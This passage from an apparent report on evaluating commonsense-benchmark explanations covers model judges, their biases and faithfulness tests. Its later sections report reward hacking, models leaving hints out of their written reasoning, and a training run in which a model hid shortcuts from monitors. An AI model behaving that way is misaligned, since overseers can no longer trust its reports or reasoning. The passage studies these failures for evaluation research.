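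RORA works better for comparing systems than for marking single explanations. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, it ranked four models in the same order as human markers did, but so did the simple gain in accuracy. For individual explanations, its correlation with the human marks was only 0.36, still much higher than the 0.05 for REV, an earlier method meant to discount leakage.

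RORA doesn't check facts either, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. In the disco example, ECQA's explanation is that New York is famous for Central Park and the Statue of Liberty "and not for disco". Disco grew up largely in New York's clubs, so both the explanation and the answer key are doubtful. The explanation can still get a high score, because it leads the second model to the answer in the key.

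The method also works poorly with a strong second model. If the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, even a perfect explanation can add only log(1 ÷ 0.98) = 0.02. Jiang and colleagues used a small version of T5, which had plenty of room to improve. A designer today would have to choose a model too weak to answer most of the questions but strong enough to use the explanations. The model would also need many explanations to train on, so the method wouldn't suit a test of 60 items.

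Even then, an explanation that helps a model may not be a good one. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, had two versions of GPT-2 explain ECQA items. People found valid reasoning in 28.5% of one version's explanations and 10.7% of the other's, and the first version also scored higher on BERTScore. But when a separate model used the explanations to answer the questions, it got 46.0% right with the better-rated ones and 46.8% with the others. The worse-rated explanations added more new information. Most of it was false, but Kunz and colleagues suggest that some of it gave the separate model useful context.

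### Language models as judges

A model judge can follow the same instructions as a human marker. It can recognise a paraphrase, detect that "smaller" has replaced "larger", and produce a reason for its mark. It can also make errors, which vary with the model and the material.

The most relevant test is Brassard and colleagues' on ACORN, because all of ACORN's explanations answer commonsense questions. They gave four language models from 2024 the human markers' guidelines, word for word, and compared the models' marks with the majority marks of the five people. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.72. The highest correlation any of the four models achieved on each criterion ranged from 0.54 for "unnecessary information" to 0.93 for "contrastive". GPT-4o's correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.90. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the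 prompt style that gave the highest correlation with the human marks.

When GPT-4o replaced one randomly chosen person, agreement among the five markers stayed about the same, with an average alpha of 0.587 compared with 0.570 for people only. By this test, the model agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. This doesn't show that the model can replace all five, because the errors of five people partly cancel out, while a single model's biases affect every mark.

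Brassard and colleagues also tried the model as an extra marker. They took random subsets of the five people, with and without a model's vote, and measured how closely the results correlated with the full panel's. Adding a model to one or two people raised the correlation by just under 0.02. With three people it lowered the correlation slightly, and with four it made almost no difference. Two people and a model reached a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for three people.

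This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The extra person was always one of the five whose votes made up the standard, so adding that person was bound to bring the result closer to it. A fairer test would compare both with the marks of a separate panel. Still, the researchers' advice to use models during development and for filtering, and people for the final evaluation, seems sensible.

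#### Marking against a list

A designer can't tell from a correlation how many bad explanations a judge passes. Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* for HumorBench, which asks models to explain cartoon captions. HumorBench tests humour, but jokes are a lot like commonsense items because people get them at once and may struggle to say why.

HumorBench has a separate marking list for each item. In one cartoon, a politician tells some woodland animals, "As a weasel, I need your vote." A good explanation must mention that people call politicians weasels as an insult, and that the word has both a literal and an insulting meaning here. The judge only decides whether each element is there, rather than rating the explanation as a whole.

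The lists needed a lot of revision. Narad and colleagues began with 655 elements and had the judge mark sample explanations ten times each. If its verdicts on an element disagreed more than 30% of the time, they rewrote or removed the element. They repeated this until less than 5% of the elements had this problem, which left 499. A former chief cartoon editor of the *New Yorker* then reviewed 30 of them and thought they were fair. The repeated marking would find vague elements, but not ones the judge misreads the same way every time.

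They then compared the judge, GPT-4o, with human experts on 300 cases. It agreed with them 92% of the time. It passed 14.8% of the explanations that lacked the element and failed 6.5% of those that had it. Narad and colleagues conclude that the judge is lenient and that HumorBench scores are an upper bound.

The numbers don't quite support this. Together, they imply that roughly four-fifths of the explanations contained the element, so there were about 16 false fails and eight false passes. The judge's score on this sample would therefore have been slightly too low. Passing every explanation would have given about 80% agreement, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds. A designer needs both error rates to interpret a score and correct it for marking errors.

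For the trophy item, a list might require the explanation to say that the trophy's size stops it from going in, because a thing must be smaller than the space it goes into. The circular explanation leaves out the second point, but so does "If the suitcase were too big, the trophy would go in easily," which is a good reason. Lists work best when every good explanation has to make the same point, as with a pun. For many commonsense items, the designer would have to list alternatives and add to them when markers find a good reason that nobody expected.

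#### Judges who see the mistake

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models from late 2025 and early 2026 marked 224 high-school students' answers to mathematics problems. The models had a reference solution and a scheme for awarding points step by step. None matched the experts' total more than 38% of the time, and even the best was at least two points off on 26% of the answers. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, the two people's totals matched 82% of the time and never differed by as much as two points.

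In one case, a student simplified an expression and wrote 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*. The experts gave 2 points out of 14, because most of the later work depended on this step. Gemini 3 Pro correctly identified the slip and labelled it a "Major Error", but awarded 11 points because the later steps would have been reasonable if the expression had been right. In another case, it correctly identified an incomplete proof and an incorrect sum, but gave 10 points where the experts gave 5.

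This is mathematics, and commonsense explanations are much shorter, but a judge could make the same sort of mistake with "The suitcase has to hold the trophy, so the suitcase is what is too big." It might detect that this contradicts the answer and still give two marks out of three for relevance and clear writing. Having the judge record each fault as a yes or no, and using ordinary code to calculate the mark, may help. Telling the judge to be careful may not. When Mao and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to verify the work before scoring, the share of answers it misjudged by at least two points rose from 29% to 35%.

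All four judges were also more accurate on models' solutions than on people's, with Gemini 3 Pro's exact matches rising from 38% to 68%. If the same is true of commonsense explanations, a judge that grades models' explanations well may still get the human score wrong, which would distort the comparison between people and models.

#### Whether judges find a planted error

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 2,092 pairs of answers that differ in one planted error. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of a correct answer, then a second version that invented a fact, reversed a logical relation, removed a qualification to make the claim too strong, or left out an essential condition. Seven judges had to choose the better answer and give a reason. The questions cover medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and common misconceptions, so the study is not mainly about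 common sense.

Most judges scored above 90% on most kinds of error. A harder set had 139 pairs in which the good answer also had a minor flaw and the bad one had some extra true statements. The best judge on this set, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 76.3% overall but 36.7% when the error was an omission, which is worse than guessing. The best score by any judge on omissions was 56.7%, which could easily be luck with only 30 such pairs. The judges probably chose the answer with more content and missed the omission.

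This matters for commonsense explanations because they often leave out a step. For example, "The trophy is big and the suitcase has a fixed size" contains nothing false, so a judge has to notice that it doesn't mention fitting.

A judge can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read 700 of the reasons that judges gave for correct choices and decided that 89% identified the planted error. The other 11% named a different fault or just said that the chosen answer was more accurate. The true share may be slightly higher than 89%, because a person checked 120 of these decisions and disagreed with ten, and in all ten the model had been too strict. But the person could see the model's decisions while checking, which may have made them agree more often.

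A judge's reasons are therefore worth reading, but they have the same faithfulness problem as the explanations it marks, and are not a reliable account of how it decided. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that details such as who had written a response, or when, influenced model judges' verdicts, but the judges often left these influences out of their stated reasons.

### What sways a judge

None of the following studies of bias is about commonsense explanations, and they don't all agree.

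Length is the best-known example. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with filler and found that three models preferred the longer version, Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o showed almost no preference. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer one, as they should. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges were much less biased towards padded answers, with scores falling from 0.547 for a very small model to about 0.13 for the best ones. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), none of 21 judges scored above 0.011 for length bias on a set of chat conversations, though the researchers warn against generalising from this. The three studies measured bias differently, so their numbers aren't comparable. A designer has to test the particular judge on explanations like the ones it will mark.

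Fluent writing can have a similar effect. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work by Wu and Aji in which judges preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones and justified this by praising the style. ACORN's fluency-improved explanations suggest a test for this. If improving a bad explanation's grammar raises a judge's mark much more than it raises people's marks, the judge is probably rewarding style.

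For a benchmark that requires explanations, the more worrying bias is towards any explanation that comes with the right answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores faulty reasoning because the result is correct. Its example is the claim that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is true, but by the same rule 3.1 would be greater than 3.22. A judge can easily make the same mistake on commonsense items, since many bad explanations will come with right answers.

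The explanation can also influence how a model marks the answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about pictures, without an answer key. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came alone, but only 29.7% of the same answers when a plausible explanation came with them. They also became less likely to reject right answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and barely reflected the change.

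The extra text alone wasn't the cause, because empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter and explanations that belonged to a different question made them much stricter. Two of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. For the others, Cai and colleagues found that warning the judges or telling them to solve the question first gave limited and uneven protection. A commonsense benchmark with an answer key can avoid most of this problem by having a program mark the answer and using the judge only for the explanation.

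Judges can also defer to earlier marks. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge had to check whether an AI agent had copied 200 rows of a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there, but when it was first shown a false "expert" report that the job had failed, it scored the work 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it. This is only one case, but hiding earlier marks from a judge has no drawback.

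Taking a majority vote among several judges may do little to solve these problems, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives a majority accuracy of 81.6%, which is only 1.6 percentage points better than a single judge.

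### Validating a judge before using it

The designer should first settle everything that could change the marks, including the exact version of the model, its instructions and the format of its reply. The human markers' guidelines are a good starting point for the instructions, since they worked best in ACORN. The designer can adjust the instructions on one set of explanations, but has to test the model on another. Otherwise the instructions may work better on the test set than on new explanations.

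The test set should contain explanations from several systems and from people, all on items from the benchmark. People mark and adjudicate them as in ordinary hand marking, without seeing the judge's marks. The set needs plenty of bad explanations, as a set for testing human markers does. HumorBench had only about 54 bad explanations, so its judge's false pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 27%.

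Good systems may produce few bad explanations, so the designer can look for extra ones, as Li and colleagues did. Their check of 120 reasons included all 78 that the judge had rejected. This makes the rare cases easier to study, but it means the raw agreement of 91.7% doesn't apply to ordinary use. After reweighting for how often rejections normally occur, they estimated agreement at 98.6%. The false pass and false fail rates should come from cases chosen without regard to the judge's verdicts, because a sample full of its rejections will distort both.

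The designer then adds explanations with known faults, and harmless variations on good ones. For the trophy item, they might start with the sentence "A trophy that is larger than the suitcase cannot fit inside it" and test the following changes:

| Change | What the judge should do |
|---|---|
| Replace "larger" with "smaller" | Fail it |
| Replace the sentence with "The trophy is too big because of its size" | Fail it as circular |
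| Leave out any mention of fitting | Fail it, if the guidelines require that step |
| Add three true sentences about trophies | Give the same mark for the reason |
| Rewrite it in clumsy but clear English | Give the same mark for the reason |
| Say instead that a bigger suitcase would solve the problem | Pass it |

People should mark these variations too, in case a change did more than the designer intended. If the judge compares two explanations at a time, it should see each pair in both orders, and a verdict should count only if it stays the same. The judge should also mark some explanations several times, because a judge that gives different marks to the same explanation isn't usable.

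The results should include the judge's false pass and false fail rates for each criterion, and separately for each system's explanations and for people's. In HumorBench, the false pass rate was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations and nearly 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Each figure is based on only a few bad explanations, so the difference may be due to chance. If it were real, a judge with good overall accuracy would still favour one system over the other.

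The designer should decide how accurate the judge must be before seeing the results, based on what the score is for. A reasonable standard is that the judge disagrees with the adjudicated marks no more often than a fresh human marker does. For choosing between versions during development, a less accurate judge may be good enough if its errors are similar for every version. If two systems differ by two points and the judge's error rates are uncertain by ten, people will have to mark the explanations to establish which system is better.

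A judge can pass the test on some criteria and fail it on others. The designer might use it to determine which answer an explanation supports, and have people decide whether the explanation contains enough new information. Even on the criteria the judge passes, people should keep marking a random sample, perhaps 50 explanations from each new system, because newer systems may make mistakes that weren't in the test set. If the company behind the judge replaces the model, the designer has to run the whole test again and re-mark the older systems before comparing them with new ones.

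## How the explanation relates to the answer

Careful graders can establish that an explanation is good, but not whether asking for it changed the answer or whether the stated reason influenced the choice. If the request changes answers, scores from a benchmark that requires explanations aren't comparable with answer-only scores. And if the stated reason didn't influence the choice, a good explanation is little help in predicting how the system will answer the next question.

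### Which comes first

A language model writes its reply a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece can depend only on the text before it. Suppose a model answers the frisbee question with "The air, because a frisbee in play is flying from one player to another." It wrote "the air" before the explanation, so the explanation can't have affected the answer. The same knowledge may have produced both, but we can't be sure of that from the text alone.

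If the instructions ask for the explanation first, the model might write "A frisbee in play is flying from one player to another, so it is in the air." The answer can then depend on the explanation, but it doesn't have to, because the model may have settled on "air" before writing the explanation and then produced a reason to support it.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they reply, often where the user can't see it. For these models, it matters much less whether the answer or the explanation comes first in the reply, because the model can already have reached the answer "air" in its reasoning. The explanation that markers read is written separately and may not resemble that reasoning at all.

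Asking for the answer before the explanation is more likely to keep the answer score close to what it would be if no explanation were required. The score may still change, because telling a model that it must explain its answer may affect how it reasons beforehand. If the explanation comes first, the model can use that reasoning to choose its answer, but a flawed explanation can also lead it to a wrong one.

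### What the request does to accuracy

In the most detailed recent measurement, *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. Two of the four versions of each problem included a red herring, a passage of about 37 words that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. One version with the red herring and one without it ended with the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." The models answered every version five times, which produced 45,402 usable responses.

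A model judge, Grok 4.3, marked whether each answer was correct. When the prompt asked for an explanation, it also marked whether the reasoning matched the worked solution and whether the answer followed from the reasoning. A second judge re-marked 2,750 of these responses and agreed with the first on 97.6%.

| Version | Right answer | Gave an explanation | Correct reasoning | Answer follows from reasoning |
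|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain problem, no request | 55.2% | 61.2% | not reported | not reported |
| Red herring, no request | 43.6% | 55.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Plain problem, explanation requested | 62.2% | 93.2% | 57.9% | 85.9% |
| Red herring, explanation requested | 49.1% | 92.4% | 45.9% | 84.6% |

Requesting an explanation raised accuracy by about six percentage points, from 49% to 56% across both kinds of problem. The standard error was 1.6 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The cost per right answer rose only from 2.8 to 3.1 cents.

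The experiment tests the effect of asking for explanations rather than of giving them. Models explained 58% of their answers without being asked and 93% when asked. If the whole gain in accuracy came from the extra explanations, each one would have raised the chance of a right answer by about 18 percentage points (0.062 ÷ 0.345). That estimate is probably too high, because the request may also have led models to write fuller explanations when they would have explained anyway.

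The last column of the table shows that a coherent explanation is weak evidence of a correct answer. On plain problems, the answer followed from the reasoning in 85.9% of responses but was right in only 62.2%, so a wrong answer followed from the reasoning in at least 23.7%. With the red herring, that figure was at least 35.5%. The red herring hardly affected coherence, but it lowered accuracy by 13 points when the prompt requested an explanation. Accuracy fell by about as much without the request, so asking for an explanation did not help the models ignore the red herring.

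Explanations are meant to catch right answers given without correct reasoning. These made up at least 4.3% of responses to the plain problems.

The six-point gain probably doesn't carry over to common sense. An economics problem takes several steps, and writing them down gives the model intermediate results to work from, but working out where a frisbee is has no intermediate results. The finding about coherence seems more likely to carry over, because a model can reason coherently from a wrong first idea in any subject. Designers can also use the same method, running every item with and without the request for an explanation. For the version without it, they should tell the model to reply with the answer alone, since many models otherwise explain themselves unasked.

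The best-known measurements on commonsense questions come from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Wang and colleagues showed models a few worked examples so that they would write out their steps before answering. This raised the score of PaLM, a large Google model of the time, from 78.1% to 79.9% on CommonsenseQA and from 68.6% to 77.8% on StrategyQA, where a question usually requires several facts. For *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague, Yin and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers and ran their own tests. They found that writing out the steps produced large gains mainly in mathematics and logic, and much smaller ones elsewhere. Current models already get most of the older commonsense questions right, so writing out the steps can't add much to their scores.

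### When a written reason helps a model answer

An explanation can also come from someone other than the model answering the question. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, gave a small T5 model CommonsenseQA questions along with the human-written explanations from CoS-E and ECQA. They wanted to know whether the explanations helped because they contained useful knowledge or because they leaked the answer.

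They sorted 1,221 CoS-E explanations by hand. One question asks what would not be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its general shape, and the answer is "full of air". The explanation, "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it," supplies the necessary knowledge and leaves the model to draw the conclusion. Only 59 explanations were like this. The explanation for where to find a cheap book, "discount shop retail shop", was more typical, and it only gives away the answer (a discount store). The table shows the model's accuracy with each type of explanation after training with 5% or 30% of the CoS-E explanations.

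| Explanation | Questions | Accuracy, 5% in training | Accuracy, 30% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, no leak | 59 | 59.9% | 73.6% |
| Knowledge and leak | 82 | 87.4% | 94.7% |
| Leak, no knowledge | 547 | 89.0% | 96.5% |
| Neither | 533 | 54.7% | 56.7% |

With no explanations at test time, the same models scored about 53% to 54% on the full set. Explanations with neither knowledge nor a leak therefore made almost no difference to scores, and a leak raised scores by about the same amount whether or not the explanation also contained knowledge.

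Knowledge alone seems to have helped, but less than the 47% improvement reported by Sun and colleagues suggests. That figure is a relative gain, from 40.7% to 59.9% accuracy, or from 24 of the 59 questions to about 35. The comparison model had never trained with explanations, and adding them lowered its accuracy on the full set from 57.0% to 46.1%, so part of the improvement must come from learning how to handle the extra text. The results after more training are better evidence. Accuracy was 73.6% with explanations that gave knowledge without leaking the answer, and 56.7% with empty explanations. However, the two groups contain different questions, and 59 questions is a small sample.

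Sun and colleagues also used the QuaRTz dataset, in which each explanation is a general rule that can't leak the answer. One question asks whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, and the rule is that a given volume of a denser substance weighs more. T5 scored 70.9% without the rules and 81.5% after training with rules for all the training questions. With rules for 30% of the training questions or fewer, it scored about the same as without any. A small model apparently has to train on many examples with explanations before it can benefit from them, even when the explanations are true and relevant.

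A model can also use the order of an explanation's sentences as a shortcut to the answer. ECQA's explanations always address the right option first and then reject the others. After training with 5% of them, T5 scored 93.9% when given explanations in that order, but 76.7% when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

When one T5 model wrote the explanations and another used them to answer, accuracy never exceeded 47%, ten points below a model that answered directly. Current models write far better explanations, so the size of the loss is out of date, but the result shows that explaining first can lower accuracy if the explanations are bad.

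### Testing whether the stated reason mattered

Researchers can't observe whether a model's reason produced its answer, so they change something and see what happens. The most common test of written explanations comes from Atanasova and colleagues (2023), and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* applies it to ECQA and to the nonsensical statements from SemEval. A program inserts adjectives before nouns in the question and asks the model to answer and explain again. If the answer changes, the inserted word must have affected it, so the new explanation should mention that word.

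Suppose a model answers "the air" to "Where is a frisbee in play likely to be?" The program then changes "a frisbee" to "a wooden frisbee".

| New answer | New explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The air | Any | No information |
| A park | "A wooden frisbee is too heavy to fly far, so it will mostly be on the grass in a park." | Pass |
| A park | "People often play frisbee in parks." | Fail |
| A park | "The frisbee is wooden, but that is irrelevant. People often play frisbee in parks." | Pass, though it shouldn't |

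The explanation about people playing in parks is true and sounds natural, and a marker might give it a decent score. But it applies equally well to an earlier question that the model answered differently. The two questions differed only in the word "wooden", which the explanation doesn't mention.

The last row shows a known weakness. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) points out that the test checks only whether the word appears, so saying that the word doesn't matter counts as a mention. By the same logic, a model could pass every time by copying the whole question into its explanation.

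The test can also miss a reason that matters. If the question already contains enough to settle the answer, adding another good reason doesn't change the answer, although the model may be relying on both. An insertion can also leave the question without a right answer. Suppose the model has to find the nonsensical statement in a pair, and that statement is "John put an elephant into the fridge." Inserting "toy" before "elephant" makes it sensible, so neither statement is nonsensical. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* defends keeping such items because the model still has some reason for its choice.

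A model's answer can also change by chance. In the economics experiment, the models answered each version five times at the setting meant to make their output as repeatable as possible. Akimitsu still found that when the models were asked to explain their answers to the plain problems, they changed their answer about 0.6 times per set of five. If a model sometimes switches from "air" to "park" on the original question, a switch on the version with "wooden" may also be due to chance. Asking the original question several times would show how often the answer changes on its own.

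The rate of unfaithful explanations also depends on whether researchers divide by all the questions or only by those where the answer changed. Suppose they test 100 questions, at least one inserted word changes the answer to 40 of them, and in 10 of those 40 a new explanation omits the word responsible. The rate is 25% of the 40 questions but only 10% of all 100. A model that rarely changes its answers will have a low rate over all questions, however bad its explanations are. Researchers who try more words per question will also tend to find more failures, because one omission is enough to count against the question.

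Other tests change more than one word, or change the explanation instead. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a language model lists the pieces of information in a question that might influence the answer, then rewrites the question to change only one of them. It also checks whether the edited question is coherent, which should catch some of the ruined items. In the frisbee question, the relevant information is that people are playing. If a model's explanation cites this as a reason for its answer, changing it to "after the game" ought to change the answer.

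*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) covers tests in which the model has to make a checkable claim about its answer. The model might list the words that determined its answer, or write an edited question that it would answer differently. Researchers then delete the listed words or give the model the edited question, and check whether its answer changes. These explanations are easy to test, but most people would give a low mark to "in play" alone as an explanation of why the frisbee is in the air.

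*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on the explanation. The model answers a question from an explanation, edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, and answers again. If the answer doesn't change to match the edit, the explanation probably wasn't determining it. A model could reasonably fail this test on commonsense questions. For example, if it has learned that frisbees fly, it may disregard an explanation that contradicts this.

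*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tests the reasons models give for rejecting an option. If a model says it rejected an option because a fact was missing, the researchers supply the fact and see whether the choice changes. For example, a model might reject "park" on the grounds that the question doesn't give the game's location. If it still answers "air" after being told that the game is in a park, the missing fact didn't determine its choice. "Air" is still the better answer, so the model would have chosen correctly but given the wrong reason.

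### How much models leave out

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged using it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

These questions weren't about common sense, and the figures cover only cases where a planted hint changed the model's answer, so they don't mean that 75% of Claude's reasoning was unfaithful. Models may mention ordinary reasons more often, since there is no reason to leave them out. Still, a shortcut in a benchmark is more like a hint than an ordinary reason, because it points to the answer without being a good reason to choose it. A designer who hopes that explanations will reveal shortcuts needs models to mention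 the kind of influence that these models usually left out.

Both models are old, but the written reasoning of newer models doesn't necessarily reveal more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models reason without writing out their steps, and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning silently. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, can increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

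Silent reasoning matters more for common sense than for economics. A model that has to write down intermediate results to solve a hard problem can't easily omit them and still reach the answer, but it can work out that the trophy is too big without writing anything. Its explanation could then be quite different without affecting its choice, so commonsense items are among the worst places to expect an explanation to be faithful just because the model wrote it before the answer.

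### Training models to explain well

A penalty on the wrong text can make this worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts here were ways of earning reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The passage, as quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives these changes over the course of training:

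- Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80. That is a drop of about 10%, much less than 61%, perhaps because the 61% figure measures words and the model also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention.

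Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run. This is one small run, so the percentages may not apply to other models.

Marks for explanations could have the same effect. Suppose a developer trains a model to earn high marks on trophy items, and the model always picks the noun named first. "I picked the first noun" is a faithful explanation but gets no marks, while an explanation about objects and the spaces they go into gets full marks. Training will therefore teach the model to write about objects and spaces, which raises its explanation score and removes the evidence of the shortcut. The model will still pick the first noun, as long as that noun is usually right.

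The comparison is inexact because Google penalized reasoning that the model wrote before acting, while a benchmark marks an explanation written for readers. A developer could reward good explanations and leave the reasoning alone, which might keep the reasoning more honest. But the explanations would still earn higher marks by becoming more convincing, because the marker can check only how convincing they are. Most chat models have already had some training of this kind, since developers reward replies that people or other models rate highly.

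Designers can at least avoid making the problem worse with their own marks by keeping some items and the detailed marking guidelines private. They can also ask developers whether they trained a model on explanations marked in a similar way. If the developers did, a higher explanation score shows that the model has become better at explaining, but it is weak evidence that the model stopped using shortcuts.

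### What an unfaithful explanation still shows

An explanation doesn't have to reflect how the model chose its answer if the benchmark is meant to test only what a system knows. A model that answers by picking the first noun but correctly explains why the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase still has the knowledge in some form and can put it into words. That may be enough for a tutoring program, since a pupil doesn't care how the system picked its answer.

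An explanation given after the answer may be weaker evidence of knowledge. A model that has guessed "the trophy" only has to find a reason for that answer, much like the people who wrote the explanations in CoS-E and ECQA with the answer key in front of them. This is easier than using the knowledge to find the answer. One check is to have the model justify "the suitcase" as well and mix those explanations in with the others before marking. If markers pass both kinds equally often, the model can produce an acceptable explanation for either answer, and it would be hard to tell which explanations reflect knowledge.

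The reply doesn't show that the system's right answers came from its knowledge, or that it will be right when the shortcut stops working. That may be acceptable to a tutoring company, but not to the owner of a warehouse robot, because a robot that explains perfectly why the top sack has to move first may still pull out the bottom one.

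## Combining the marks and reading the score

Suppose a system answers 100 commonsense questions and explains each answer, and careful markers sort the results as follows:

| | Good reason | Poor reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

A designer can calculate three scores from this table. The answer-only score is 60 + 25 = 85%, and the explanation-only score is 60 + 5 = 65%. The joint score, which counts an item only if both the answer is right and the explanation is good, is 60%.

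The answer-only score is evidence that the system will choose the right answer to about 85% of similar questions. A developer whose users see only the answers may need only this score, although the prediction can fail if the new questions lack a shortcut that the old ones contained. The explanation-only score is evidence that the system can state relevant everyday knowledge for about 65% of the questions. It includes the five good reasons that came with wrong answers, some of which may be sensible readings that the designer never considered. The joint score is evidence that the system can do both on the same question, which a pupil needs from a tutoring program. None of the three scores shows that the system used its stated reason to reach its answer.

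Nobody can work out the joint score from the other two. If a model gives 85 right answers and 65 good reasons on 100 items, the number of items with both could be anything from 50 to 65. The average of the two scores is 75% in every case, so reporting only the average would hide this difference. Visual Commonsense Reasoning already has a joint rule, but a designer who adopts one should still publish all four cells of the table so readers can calculate whichever score suits their purpose.

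The four cells also show whether good reasons tend to come with right answers. Here, 71% of the right answers have a good reason (60 of 85), compared with 33% of the wrong ones (5 of 15). This gap would appear if the system's knowledge helped it answer, but also if the markers graded explanations of right answers more generously.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying knowledge or ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" but knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to expect them to fall, yet they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one that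 rests on a surface. They may drop things just because they have poor control of their hands.

Sometimes poor performance does reflect a lack of competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with human children and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone therefore recommends removing the obstacle and testing again, which can show whether a difference in performance reflects a difference in competence or only the obstacle.

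Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that AI researchers apply the distinction in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model with a high score lacks the ability, but seldom ask whether a model with a low score has it. In one of their examples, from Winogrande, someone making lamps puts glow sticks in jars and has to get larger jars because something was too big. The question is whether that was the jars or the glow sticks. An experimental model that can vary how much it computes before answering chose "jars" after a few steps and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more, so its early mistake didn't show that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

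Having to explain an answer can be the same kind of obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank in which language models often did better on grammar when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to two sentences than when they asked the models which sentence was better. A model can apparently follow a rule of grammar and still fail to answer a question about it. Some of the 25 right answers with poor reasons could likewise come from knowledge that the system can't put into words, and the joint score counts them the same as lucky guesses.

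### Marking the rules as well as the answers

The clearest study of cases where only the answer or only the explanation is right uses abstract puzzles rather than everyday questions. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded, on ConceptARC. It has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models had to write down the rule as well as the finished grid.

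The researchers classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended or incorrect. In one puzzle, the change is to remove the top and bottom objects. One person wrote just that, which counted as intended. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. This counted as unintended because it fits all the examples, but only by coincidence. A rule from o3, to remove all the smallest objects, counted as incorrect because it doesn't fit every example.

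One researcher classified each rule and another reviewed the classification. In a separate check on 192 rules, four markers working independently agreed 84.8% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.70. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which online participants saw the puzzles as pictures.

The table shows how often each solver produced the right grid and what kinds of rule it gave when it did. The models received the grids as text and could run Python code.

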